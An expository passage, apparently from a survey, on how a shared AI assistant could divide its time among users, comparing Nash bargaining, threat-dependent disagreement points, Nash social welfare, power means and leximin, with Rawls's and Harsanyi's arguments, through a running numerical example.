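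The possibility that outside events will end the talks gives an intermediate result. Suppose that the users get 0 while they wait, but that the provider may withdraw the assistant at any moment, after which Ana would have 4 and Ben 0. The paper's formula for disagreement utility multiplies the breakdown utility by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρ is the user's discount rate, a measure of impatience. If the two rates are equal, Ana's disagreement utility is 2 and she gets 60% of the week. She gets little more than half if λ is much smaller than ρ, and nearly 70% if it is much larger.

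Experimental evidence supports treating outside options as floors. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the predictions of this approach with those of the then common practice of using outside options as the disagreement utilities in the Nash solution. They report that the floor prediction did well by comparison.

The prediction also depends on when people can leave. In the model above, Ana must hear Ben's offer before she goes, which gives him a last chance to keep her. The economist Avner Shaked found that if people can leave as soon as the other side refuses their own offer, as in deals over the telephone, there are several equilibria, and in some of them, threatening that an offer is final works. A user who can cancel a subscription with one click may be closer to the telephone case. If an assistant imposes a division without any talks, the modeller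 has to choose when people can leave and justify that choice.

### Threats

Ben can improve his bargaining position by making Ana's worse. Suppose he gains the power to delete some of her files, which would put her at −5 and leave him at 0, and he commits to doing so if they fail to agree. The disagreement point is now (−5, 0), and the Nash solution gives him three-quarters of the week without his deleting anything. If Ana then finds a way to impose a loss of 2 on Ben, the disagreement point moves to (−5, −2) and the even split returns. Both users have spent effort on ways to harm each other and neither has gained from it, but failing to agree would now hurt them both.

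Nash analysed this kind of contest in 1953. In his *threat game*, each person first chooses a binding threat, a strategy they will follow if the talks fail. The threats determine the disagreement point, and the Nash solution from that point determines what each person receives. People therefore choose threats for their effect on the bargain, not for what they would get by carrying them out. Nash proved that for two people the game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

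When threats set the disagreement point, bargaining can leave someone worse off than if nobody had negotiated. In a two-person example from Treutlein, the equilibrium without an agreement gives each person a utility of 3. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives each person 4. But the second person could take an action that would lower their own utility to 2 and the first person's to −3. If both choose threats in the way Nash described, the second person threatens to take this action, and the agreement gives the second person 4.75 and the first person 2.5, which is less than the 3 the first person would have had without negotiating.

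Such threats work only if people believe them. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can bind themselves to a threat, since a person whose threat has failed usually has no wish to carry it out. Software may make threats more believable, because a user could instruct a program to retaliate automatically. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, treats systems capable of credible commitments as a particular danger.

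In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor (2022) traces the problem to the seemingly harmless assumption that gaining an option never leaves a person with less. The post concerns a related rule for people who can pay each other, the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value. Each person's fallback is the strategy that most raises their own payoff relative to the other's, and they split the gains from cooperating equally. Under this rule, someone who invents a harm that another person would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor rejects the assumption using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. Installing a steering wheel gives that driver another option but makes them do worse.

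Diffractor proposes to count only fallbacks that people would choose for their own benefit if the talks failed. This would allow Ana's fallback of buying her own assistant but exclude Ben's threat to delete her files, since he gains nothing from deleting them. In game-theoretic terms, the disagreement point becomes an equilibrium again. Diffractor prefers *correlated* equilibria, in which people may coordinate using a shared random signal, partly because they are easier to compute. But many games have more than one correlated equilibrium, and the proposal doesn't determine which to use. A reader replied that people would gain by changing their preferences before bargaining. Ben might learn to enjoy deleting files, or claim that he does, so that his threat would count.

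Later in the same series, Diffractor suggested the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. In a simple bargaining problem, the disagreement point matters only because it limits what each person can demand. With a straight frontier like Ana and Ben's, we find the most each user could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, and take the outcome midway between these two extremes. When Ben threatens to delete Ana's files, the extremes are still (10, 0) and (0, 4), so the outcome stays at (5, 2). When Ana can buy an assistant worth 4, Ben can demand no more than 2.4, and the outcome is (7, 1.2), the same as Nash's. The ROSE value therefore reflects good alternatives but is unaffected by this kind of threat. A threat that spoils only the responses the victim would prefer can still benefit the threatener, but the amount depends on how much the threatener stands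 to gain, not on how badly the victim would suffer. On curved frontiers there may also be several ROSE outcomes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, has suggested that a person under threat accept an unfair demand only with a probability low enough to make it unprofitable for the person demanding. If Ana thinks an even split is fair and Ben demands three-quarters of the week, worth 3 to him, she can accept with a probability just under two-thirds. Ben then expects slightly less than the 2 he would get from a fair offer. If he makes the threat anyway, Ana expects about 0 instead of the 2.5 she would get by giving in, so the tactic protects her only if Ben knows about it beforehand.

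The Center on Long-Term Risk works on a more modest goal, *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. They can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about what is fair, so they would not give either Ana or Ben a larger share.

An assistant that imposes a division could refuse to count harms that users would inflict only to influence it. This seems right, but the assistant would need a view about what would otherwise have happened. As Treutlein notes, whether a proposal is extortion or a fair trade depends on the default outcome we compare it with.

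### Unequal alternatives

The disagreement point can seem unfair even when nobody makes a threat. If Ana can afford her own assistant and Ben can't, and her alternative counts as the disagreement point, both the Nash solution and the ROSE value give her 70% of the shared one. She gets more of a common resource because she already had more money, which adds to the inequality between them.

The usual reply is that a user who does worse by sharing than alone will leave. If the users split the cost of the assistant and Ben can't pay for it alone, he loses everything if Ana leaves, so he benefits if she stays. This is a good reason to give Ana at least 4, but not to give her 7, because the even split already gives her 5 and she would do worse by leaving. Someone who accepts the reply can treat 4 as a floor and choose the fairest division above it, the way bargainers treat an outside option.

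Anyone who defends measuring gains from 4 must also claim that Ana is entitled to her alternative and that sharing should divide only what it adds. On this view, she brings the equivalent of 0.4 of a week, sharing creates another 0.6, and each user gets half of that 0.6. The claim is more convincing if her alternative is a tool she spent months building than if she merely has a richer family. Bargaining theory cannot settle which of these cases should count. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein write that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute.

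The reply about leaving is also weaker when Ben would not be worse off if Ana left. If an employer provides the assistant for free and Ana leaves, she has her 4 and Ben has the whole week, which is worth 4 to him. No way of dividing the week gives both of them that much. They are better off apart, so Ben has no reason to accept a smaller share to keep her.

With more than two users, guaranteeing each person a floor may not keep everyone in the agreement, because some of them can leave together. In another example from Treutlein, three people would each get 3 without an agreement, and the Nash solution gives them about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). The third person gains the most but has little to offer the other two, who could get 5 each by cooperating without the third. One outcome that no group has reason to leave is (5, 5, 3), in which the third person gains nothing. Protecting an agreement against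 departures can therefore mean giving less to someone who depends on the others. A designer has to decide how likely such departures are before using them to justify an unequal division.

### How machine-learning work sets the point

A system that maximises the sum of its users' rewards needs no disagreement point, so multi-principal assistance games that use this objective can leave it undefined. Several standard methods for training one model on conflicting objectives also do without one. PCGrad, for example, compares the parameter updates that each objective would produce and removes the part of each update that opposes another. This reduces conflict between the objectives without calculating what each would have achieved separately.

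In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This makes the starting model somewhat like a default, because satisfying a group whose preferences require large changes incurs a larger penalty. The penalty is weaker than a disagreement point, since it does not guarantee that any group will end up better off than under the starting model.

Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, set the disagreement point explicitly. Their method trains a model on several *losses*, numbers that measure different kinds of error, where lower is better. It first divides the model's parameters into blocks and assigns one loss to each. It then adjusts each block to reduce only that block's loss, until the process settles near a Nash equilibrium. The resulting losses become the disagreement point. A second phase trains the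 whole model on an approximation of the Nash product, measuring each gain as the reduction in a loss since the end of the first phase.

In the main experiment, the losses were a model's errors in three regions of an equation from fluid dynamics. Foglia and colleagues report better results than with PCGrad and two other methods, but describe their experiments as limited. The first phase ends when each block has almost stopped improving by small steps, which does not establish that the model has reached a true equilibrium.

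Designers who used this method for people would face two problems. Each of the three regions had its own small network, which made the division into blocks natural. A language model has no separate sets of parameters for Ana and Ben, so an engineer would have to invent a division, and a different one could produce a different equilibrium and bargain. The method also replaces each gain with a smoothed version that is always positive, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. With the setting used in the experiments, an objective that ends up worse than its disagreement level by 1 enters the formula as a gain of about 0.001. The penalty is heavy, but large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh it, so the smoothed version does not keep the exact solution's guarantee that nobody falls below the disagreement point.

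## Nash social welfare and the range between the sum and the minimum

A designer can use Nash's product without predicting what the users would do if they failed to agree. *Nash social welfare* is the product of the users' utilities, each measured from a zero that the designer fixes in advance. Some writers instead use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product for n users, which is largest at the same outcome. If zero means a week without help, Ana and Ben again get half the week each.

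Nash social welfare uses the same formula as the bargaining solution, but it measures each user's utility from a fixed zero instead of a disagreement point, which changes with the user's alternatives. When Ana can buy her own assistant worth 4, the bargaining solution gives her 70% of the shared one, while Nash social welfare still gives her half. She gains nothing from being richer, and Ben would gain nothing by threatening her files. However, a user may do worse by sharing than alone. If Ana's own assistant were worth 7 to her, Nash social welfare would still give her 5, and she would do better to leave.

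Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, gave the rule an axiomatic basis. They assume a distinguished state, the *origin*, which is one of the worst possible for everybody. They then list several criteria for a reasonable ranking of social states and prove that only ranking states by the product of everyone's gains over the origin meets them all.

Much of the product's appeal is that rescaling one user's utilities never changes its ranking of outcomes. According to Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism*, it is the only welfare function with this property. To see why, suppose a rule with this property ranks (8, 2) above (4, 4). If we halve Ana's numbers and double Ben's, the rule must rank (4, 4) above (2, 8). But a rule that treats the users alike ranks (2, 8) equal to (8, 2), so it must also rank (4, 4) above (8, 2), which is a contradiction. The opposite ranking fails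 in the same way, so the two outcomes must tie. Both have a product of 16, and the same argument works for any two outcomes with equal products.

### What the zero does

Adding a constant c to both users' utilities changes the product to (10x + c)(4(1 − x) + c), which is largest at x = 0.5 + 0.075c. With c = 5, Ana's share rises from 50% to 87.5%. From c = 20/3 on, she gets the whole week, as she does when the assistant maximises the sum. This happens because the new product equals ab + c(a + b) + c², where a and b are the original utilities, and as c grows, the c(a + b) term outweighs ab.

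A designer can easily add such a constant by accident. This happens if "utility" covers how well the users' lives are going overall instead of only what they get from the assistant, or if a learned reward has a high baseline.

Even a simple problem may have two reasonable zero points for utility. Suppose a town lies along a road one mile long. Ana lives at the western end, Ben lives 0.6 miles east of her, and each wants a new swimming pool to be close to home. Moulin describes two ways to make utilities non-negative in problems like this. One sets each person's utility to zero when the pool is one mile from their home. The product of utilities is then largest when the pool is 0.3 miles from Ana, halfway between the two homes. The other sets each person's utility to zero when the pool is as far from their home as the road allows, which is one mile for Ana but only 0.6 miles for Ben. The product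 is then largest when the pool is 0.5 miles from Ana and 0.1 miles from Ben.

The product is also unreliable when utilities are zero or negative. Two negative numbers have a positive product, so (−3, −3) would rank above (2, 2). If a third user, Cara, has only tasks that the assistant can't do, her utility is always 0 and so is every product. Leaving her out is harmless, since no option changes anything for her. But if the assistant can help any two of three users and never all three, with no lotteries or turn-taking, someone is at 0 in every outcome, and the product can't rank the outcomes. Adding a small constant to everyone's utility breaks the tie, but then the ranking may depend on the size of the constant.

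### Power means

The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family of welfare functions, the *power means*. For a number p other than 0, the power mean of n utilities is

Mₚ = ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, because uᵖ is then close to 1 + p log u, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying utilities. As p goes to minus infinity, the lowest utility outweighs the others and the power mean approaches the minimum. For the utilities (5, 2), the power mean is 3.5 at p = 1, about 3.16 at p = 0, about 2.86 at p = −1, and 2 in the limit as p goes to minus infinity.

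When p is below 1, the best split between Ana and Ben satisfies x/(1 − x) = 2.5^(p/(1 − p)), where 2.5 is the ratio of what a whole week is worth to each of them. The last column below shows how multiplying Ben's utilities by ten affects Ana's share.

| p | Ana's share of the week | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Ana's share with Ben's utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 1 | (10, 0) | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | (7.1, 1.1) | 0.20 |
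| 0 (product) | 0.50 | (5, 2) | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.39 | (3.9, 2.5) | 0.67 |
| toward −∞ (minimum) | 0.29 | (2.9, 2.9) | 0.80 |

Ben can get more of the week by scaling up the utilities he reports when p is above 0, and by scaling them down when p is below 0. Only the product gives him no reason to do either. Balseiro and Xia (2022), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in Dynamic Fair Allocation*, mention this protection as an advantage when a planner allocates resources as they arrive. It covers only rescaling, so Ben can still gain by raising his zero. If he persuades the designer that help counts for him only once it is worth more than 1, the product gives him 62.5% of the week.

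### Why this family

The power means follow from a few axioms. Moulin starts with a continuous ranking of outcomes that treats all users alike and places an outcome higher when one user gains and nobody loses, then adds three requirements.

1. Unconcerned users don't matter. If Cara has the same utility in two outcomes, her level has no effect on which one is better. Welfare must then be a sum of terms g(uᵢ), with the same increasing function g for everyone.

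2. A common change of scale doesn't matter. If we multiply all users' utilities by the same positive number, the ranking stays the same. This leaves only powers and the logarithm as candidates for g. The result up to this point is known as the Debreu-Gorman theorem, after the economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman.

3. Equalising transfers do no harm. This is the *Pigou-Dalton transfer principle*. If utility moves from a better-off user to a worse-off one, the total stays the same and the gap between them shrinks, welfare must not fall. The principle excludes every p above 1. With p = 2, for instance, (6, 0) scores 36 and (3, 3) only 18, so the rule would favour taking everything from one user to give it to the other.

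Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, adds two requirements for the welfare number. Doubling everyone's utility must double welfare, and if everyone has a utility of 1, welfare must be 1. The earlier axioms allow any number that ranks outcomes in the same way as the power mean, but with these requirements welfare must equal the power mean. This doesn't change which outcome is chosen, but it makes it meaningful to say that Ben's utility is below the group's welfare.

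The first requirement has almost no content for Ana and Ben alone, because with only two users there is nobody left to be unconcerned, so the derivation needs at least three. For larger groups, some people reject the requirement because it rules out considering how a user ranks among the others. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, discusses the main alternative, the *Gini* family, which adds up utilities with larger weights for users who rank lower. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility doesn't affect its choices, so it avoids the trouble with c above. But in the running example, its choice changes abruptly with the weights. Ana gets the whole week if the worse-off user has a weight of 2/3 and the better-off user 1/3, while weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give the same result as the minimum.

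All of this assumes that larger numbers are better. Many machine-learning systems measure a *loss*, which designers try to reduce, and Cousins argues that there is no neutral way to convert losses into utilities. Suppose one model fails on 10% of Ana's requests and 40% of Ben's, while another fails on 25% of each. Maximising the product of the success rates favours the second model, by 0.5625 to 0.54. Minimising the product of the failure rates favours the first, by 0.04 to 0.0625, even though its failures are less equally shared. For losses, the transfer principle requires p to be at least 1, so that large losses weigh more heavily than small ones.

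### Proportional fairness and the 1/n guarantee

The two-user bargaining solution balances percentage gains against percentage losses, and Nash social welfare does the same for any number of users. Let u be the outcome with the largest product and v any other feasible outcome. If the feasible set is convex, the assistant can move a small fraction of the way from u toward v. As it starts to move, the sum of the logarithms of the utilities changes at the rate

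(v₁ − u₁)/u₁ + … + (vₙ − uₙ)/uₙ.

The users' percentage gains and losses from any feasible change cannot add up to more than zero, or u would not have had the largest product. Engineers who divide network capacity among users call this property *proportional fairness*.

The inequality guarantees each user at least 1/n of the highest utility they could get. It can be rearranged as v₁/u₁ + … + vₙ/uₙ ≤ n. Let v be the best feasible outcome for Ana. If no utility is negative, no term in the sum is negative, so her term is at most n and her utility at u is at least 1/n of her utility at v. This requires only a convex feasible set, non-negative utilities and some feasible outcome that gives everyone more than zero.

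The guaranteed amount is what each user could expect if the assistant picked one user at random and served only that person. Moulin shows that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution offers the same guarantee. No power mean except Nash welfare (p = 0) does so in general, because in the running example every other p gives either Ana or Ben less than half of the week.

With a million users, guaranteeing each person a millionth of their best outcome guarantees very little, but people who want the same thing benefit from each other's shares. Moulin imagines people in a fitness room sharing a radio with five stations, where each person likes exactly one. Maximizing the sum means playing the most popular station all the time, while maximizing the minimum means playing each station a fifth of the time, however few fans it has. Maximizing the product gives each station time in proportion to its fans, so a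 station that 30 of 100 people like is on for 30% of the time.

How much the guarantee means depends on where zero utility is set. When c = 20/3 is added to both utilities, Ana gets the whole week and Ben has a utility of 6.67 out of a possible 10.67. That is well over half of his best outcome, so the guarantee holds even though the assistant never works for him.

Nash social welfare can also treat a productive person badly. In another of Moulin's examples, two workers each have 20 hours to divide between growing corn and leisure, and each worker's utility is the smaller of their corn and their leisure. When both grow one unit an hour, each gets a utility of 10. If the first worker becomes twice as productive, maximising the product of their utilities leaves that worker at 10 and raises the other to 15. Maximising the sum is worse for the first worker, who gets 6.7 while the other gets 20.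 Of the three rules, only equalising their utilities, at 12 each, lets both gain. A user whose requests help everybody might have a similar complaint about a shared assistant.

### What each rule needs to know

The rules require different features of the utility numbers to be meaningful. *Leximin* maximises the lowest utility, then breaks ties by the second lowest, and so on. It needs the same information as the minimum rule.

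| Rule | Zero | Scale | Comparison between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | None | A common unit | Gains and losses |
| Nash social welfare | A fixed zero for each user | Any unit for each user | None, once the zeros are fixed |
| Minimum | Must match across users, but can shift for all together | Must match across users, but can change for all together | Levels: who is worse off |
| Leximin | As for the minimum | As for the minimum | Levels, for every pair of users |
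| Kalai-Smorodinsky | A disagreement or minimum utility for each user | Any unit for each user | None of utilities, only of fractions of each user's largest gain |

The remaining power means, which include the prioritarian rules, need both a meaningful zero and a common unit. Leximin needs no measure of how much worse off anyone is. Moulin notes that applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utilities leaves leximin's ranking unchanged, and that no other rule combines this property with the transfer principle.

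A common unit for different people's preferences is hard to find. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, reviews a proposal to count the steps a person can distinguish between two options and treat every step as equal. He repeats an objection by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. One voter ranks a hundred candidates in fine detail, while another sorts them into those for and against a single cause. The first voter can distinguish 99 steps between two candidates where the second sees one, but the second may well care more. An assistant that took detailed rankings as a sign of strong preferences would make the same mistake.

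Another criticism, which better measurement wouldn't answer, is that these rules use only utilities. d'Aspremont retells an example by Amartya Sen in which a rich person's utility falls from 10 to 8 and a poor person's rises from 4 to 7. The cause could be a redistributive tax, or it could be that a rich motorcyclist has fallen into a ditch, to the delight of a miserable pedestrian. Both changes count as improvements under every power mean with p at or below 1, because the numbers are identical. If Ben enjoys seeing Ana's requests fail, the designer has to decide, before applying any of these rules, whether that enjoyment counts.

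### Choosing p

One objection to the power means is that p is arbitrary. The axioms allow any value up to 1, and in the running example a designer could justify any share for Ana from 29% to the whole week by choosing a suitable p. Adopting the sum doesn't avoid the problem, because the sum is also a choice of p. The designer therefore owes the users a reason for the value chosen.

Sometimes the available information gives a reason to choose one objective in this family. If gains are comparable but the users' zeros are arbitrary, the sum is the only member whose choices don't depend on those zeros. If each user has a meaningful zero but the units are arbitrary, the product is the only member whose choices don't depend on the units. If the designer can tell only who is worse off, the same reasoning leads to leximin.

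When the zeros and units of the utility scales are meaningful, p can be interpreted as the amount of waste the designer will accept to help someone who has less. Suppose one user is twice as well off as another, and a small change would take one unit from the better-off user. At p = 1, the change is worth making only if the other user gains at least one unit. The required gain falls to about 0.71 at p = 1/2, 0.5 at p = 0 and 0.25 at p = −1, and as p approaches −∞, any gain is enough. Moving time from Ana to Ben gives him 0.4 units for each unit she loses, so at p = 0 the assistant keeps moving time until his utility is 0.4 times hers, at (5, 2). People can discuss such exchange rates and reject a value of p if they find its implications unacceptable.

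Another interpretation treats p as an attitude to risk. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, ask which decision system someone would choose without knowing which of the affected people they will be. They assume that a benefit b is worth b^α to this person, who is risk-averse if α is below 1. In their example, one system gives five people 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. They prefer the second, since one person loses very little and the other four gain. Every power mean with p above about −64 also ranks the second system higher, so a rule must be very close to the minimum to favour the equal outcome.

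Cousins's 2023 paper turns the same idea into a game in which a player designs a world and an opponent then decides who in it the player will be. An unrestricted opponent picks the worst-off person, so the player maximises the minimum. Restricting the opponent in various ways leads to the sum, the Gini rules and other power means.

The risk interpretation works for benefits such as money, accuracy or hours of help. It is harder to defend for utilities derived from people's choices among gambles, because those utilities already reflect each person's caution. Harsanyi's impartial judge averages them, and a p below 1 would make the judge more cautious on Ben's behalf than Ben is himself. In that case, a lower p has to be justified on the moral ground that gains matter more when they go to people who have less.

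The right p may also depend on what is at stake. Moulin thinks proportional shares suit a disagreement about music. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, he finds the case for choosing the fullest boat, which maximises the sum, compelling. If the radio stations broadcast news from different home towns and every listener needs news from their own, he favours equal time. A shared assistant deals with both tastes and needs, so using a single p for everything it does may be a mistake.

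How much the choice of p matters depends on the available options, and a designer can check this by solving the problem for several values of p. If Ana and Ben can only take turns, p almost entirely determines the outcome. If the assistant can also carry out the shared project worth (7.5, 3), every p from about −1.2 to 1 selects that project. Maximizing the minimum mixes the project with some time for Ben alone, which raises his utility only from 3 to about 3.5 but lowers Ana's from 7.5 to about 3.5.

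## Maxmin and leximin: putting the worst-off user first

*Maxmin*, the limiting case of the power means, makes the lowest utility as high as possible. If Ana gets a share x of the assistant's week and Ben gets the rest, their utilities are 10x and 4(1 − x). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at x = 2/7, where each user has a utility of about 2.86. Ben gets five-sevenths of the week because he benefits less from each hour of help than Ana does and needs more hours to reach the same utility.

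Because maxmin compares levels, its result depends on each user's scale and zero point. If we double Ana's utilities, the levels are equal when 20x = 4(1 − x), so her share falls from 2/7 to 1/6. Suppose instead that she has a second assistant, worth 4 to her, that she will keep using in any case. This made no difference to the Nash bargaining solution, but if we add the 4 to her level, Ben is never better off than she is, so maxmin gives him the whole week. A designer has to decide whether a user's level covers their whole life or only what this assistant does for them.

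### Waste, and how leximin avoids it

Maxmin can allow waste. If Ben has only half a week of tasks, his utility cannot exceed 2, so neither can the lowest utility. Every plan that gives Ben his half-week and Ana at least a fifth of the week reaches this maximum. Giving Ana the whole other half would raise her utility to 5, but maxmin ranks that plan no higher than one that leaves her at 2 and the assistant idle for 30% of the week.

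*Leximin* breaks this tie by comparing the second-lowest utilities, 5 and 2, so Ana gets her half-week. Leximin never ranks an outcome above one with a higher minimum, and its choice is always Pareto-efficient. Heidari and colleagues note that the ranking given by the power means approaches leximin as p goes to minus infinity, although the value of the means approaches the minimum.

No welfare function can represent leximin exactly, as *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) states. Suppose one could do so for two users. For every number t, it would have to score (t, t + 2) above (t, t + 1), which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different values of t cannot overlap, because any rise in the lowest utility outweighs everything else. Each gap contains at least one rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as real numbers, but there are fewer.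 Software can still apply leximin by maximising the lowest utility, holding it fixed, maximising the second lowest, and so on. It can also approximate leximin by giving the lowest utility a weight of 1, the second lowest a small weight α, the third α², and so on. With α = 0.01, though, a gain of more than 100 for the better-off of two users outweighs a loss of 1 for the worse-off.

### From a two-person axiom to absolute priority

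The economist Peter Hammond showed that leximin is the only consistent ranking of outcomes that meets three conditions.

1. Anonymity: exchanging the users' utilities makes an outcome neither better nor worse.
2. Strong Pareto: an outcome is better than another if some user is better off in it and nobody is worse off.
3. Hammond equity: suppose two outcomes differ only for two users, and the same user is worse off in both. The outcome in which that user has more and the other has less is at least as good, whatever the amounts.

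To see how these axioms lead to leximin, compare (10, 1) with (3, 2). Hammond equity implies that (1.9, 1.5) is at least as good as (10, 1), because the worse-off user gains 0.5 and the better-off user loses 8.1 but stays ahead. Strong Pareto implies that (3, 2) is better than (1.9, 1.5), so (3, 2) is also better than (10, 1). The same steps work whenever one outcome has a higher minimum. If the minimums are equal, as with (5, 2) and (2, 4), we can use anonymity to rewrite the second as (4, 2), and strong Pareto then implies that (5, 2) is better.

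The argument extends to any number of users. Suppose a million users are at 10 and one is at 1. We can lower the million to 2.5 one at a time, raising the last user by half a millionth at each step. By Hammond equity, no step makes the outcome worse. At the end the last user has 1.5. Everyone is better off with the million at 3 and the last user at 2, so that outcome must also be better than the original. Hammond (1979) proved a general result of this kind in *Equity in Two Person Situations*. If choices that affect only two people always follow leximin, then all choices must, provided that people's welfare can take any form and that the ranking of two options depends only on those two options.

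Anonymity is reasonable when each user counts once, though it would need changing if Ana spoke for a household. Strong Pareto is hard to reject when nobody resents another's gain. Hammond equity is the controversial premise. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) states the Pigou-Dalton principle for the same kind of transfer, but only when the total stays the same. Hammond equity drops this condition, so it allows transfers that lose almost everything taken from the better-off user. Cousins uses a similar step to get from the Gini rules to the minimum, requiring that some small enough transfer to a worse-off user be an improvement at any rate of loss. Someone who would not take an hour from Ana to save Ben a second rejects Hammond equity, but can still accept any power mean with a finite p below 1.

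### What Rawls claimed

Machine-learning papers often call maxmin "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls and his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society's basic institutions if they did not know their own position, talents or interests. He argued that they would judge each arrangement by its worst position. His *difference principle* therefore evaluates institutions by how well the least advantaged do under them. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, notes that Rawls preferred a leximin version where a more specific principle was needed.

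Rawls meant his difference principle for society's basic institutions, not for every decision, and he did not state it in terms of utility. He measured advantage by "primary goods" such as income and opportunity, gave basic liberties priority over the difference principle, and doubted that we can compare different people's utilities. In a 1974 reply to critics, which Harsanyi quotes, he wrote that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for how a doctor should treat patients. Dividing one assistant's week between Ana and Ben by comparing their utilities is therefore quite different from what he defended. A model that hundreds of millions of people depend on is more like a basic institution, but even there his principle would not require its developers to equalise satisfaction scores.

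### A user who is hard to please

Suppose a third user, Cem, joins Ana and Ben, and the assistant's whole week is worth only 0.1 to him. Maxmin equalizes the three utilities, so 10a = 4b = 0.1c, where a, b and c are Ana's, Ben's and Cem's shares of the week. Cem gets about 97% of the week, and everyone has a utility of about 0.097.

Maximising the product gives each user a third of the week and utilities of about 3.33, 1.33 and 0.033. Compared with that split, maxmin raises Cem's utility by about 0.063 and lowers Ana and Ben's combined utility by about 4.47, so they lose roughly 71 units for each unit he gains. A milder priority for the worst-off reduces the problem, but the power mean with p = −1 still gives Cem 79% of the week.

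Cem's share grows as the assistant becomes less useful to him. If a week of its time were worth 0.01 to him, he would get more than 99% of it. But if it were worth exactly nothing to him, the lowest utility would be 0 whatever the assistant did, so leximin would maximize the second lowest by dividing the whole week between Ana and Ben. So a difference too small to measure could determine whether Cem gets nearly all the assistant's time or none.

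How unfair this seems depends on why his number is so low. Cem may speak a language the assistant handles badly and need help with medical forms, or he may have very exacting taste in prose. Maxmin treats the two cases alike. It also rewards him for appearing harder to please than he is.

### Harsanyi's objections

Harsanyi starts with maximin as a rule for one person's decisions. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin rules out Chicago because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is and however good the job. The same reasoning would forbid crossing a street. Harsanyi argues that following maximin is sensible only where it leads to roughly the same choices as maximising expected utility.

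Harsanyi's moral examples follow the same pattern. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would live a few more months if treated. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. In another, a society can spend an indivisible surplus on teaching advanced mathematics to a gifted student or on training that would bring a small improvement to a person with a severe intellectual disability. The principle favours the training, though the student would gain far more.

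The antibiotic case is less decisive than the education case because it depends on how bad each patient's death would be. Whichever patient gets the drug, the other dies at once. If the two deaths are equally bad, the lowest utilities tie, so leximin compares the survivors and gives the drug to the healthier patient. Harsanyi's reading requires the cancer patient's early death to be worse, perhaps because illness has already made that person's life harder. The education case doesn't need such an assumption, since the disabled person is worse off than the student whichever way the money goes.

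Rawls accepted implications of this kind. He held that giving one person's interests priority because it produces more total satisfaction treats the other person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that treating someone as a means involves using their body or abilities, which is different from denying them a resource they had no prior right to. He added that if denial were enough, refusing a great need in order to meet a trivial one would be the worse offence. His reply fits the shared assistant well, since neither Ana nor Cem has a prior right to its time.

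Harsanyi also rejects the distinction between macro and micro principles. A health service deciding whether to favour the most treatable or the most hopeless patients faces the antibiotic problem for hundreds of thousands of people, and he asks at what number the moral principle is supposed to change. He is right that numbers alone make no difference, but a defender of Rawls could reply that institutions shape people's prospects over a lifetime, which gives the worst-off a stronger claim on institutions than on any single decision.

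Even so, Harsanyi accepts maximin as an approximation in areas such as taxation, because it needs little detail about people's utility functions. An assistant's designer could use it in the same way when it is clear who is doing badly but not by how much. The designer would have to check for users like Cem, for whom the approximation fails.

### Changing what the minimum is about

A defender of priority for the worst-off can restrict what counts as utility. If the assistant counts only hours of help, not satisfaction, maxmin gives Ana, Ben and Cem each a third of the week. But this ignores differences in what people need. Harsanyi remarks that we should judge a fish-heavy diet for a student dormitory by whether those students like fish. Similarly, if Cem needs twice as long to complete the same form, equal hours leave him with less done.

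Another option is to measure gains instead of levels. This works well for Harsanyi's examples, because in both of them whoever misses out gains nothing, so the lowest gains tie and leximin favours the larger of the two possible gains. It doesn't change the result in Cem's case, because all three users start from 0 and their gains equal their levels.

A designer could also cap claims, for example by limiting each user to half of the week. Cem would then get half, and leximin would divide the rest so that Ana and Ben have about 1.43 each. But the cap is hard to justify. An equal claim to the assistant's time might support a limit of one-third, but that would amount to splitting the week equally.

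Measuring each user's gain as a fraction of their largest possible gain solves the problem, since an equal split gives everyone a third of that maximum. The table compares this with the other two versions of maxmin. The first two columns use the earlier example with only Ana and Ben, with a disagreement point of (4, 0) because Ana could buy her own assistant.

| What the assistant equalises | Ana's share, with a fallback worth 4 | The same, with Ana's utilities doubled | Cem's share, with three users and no fallbacks |
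|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 29% | 17% | 97% |
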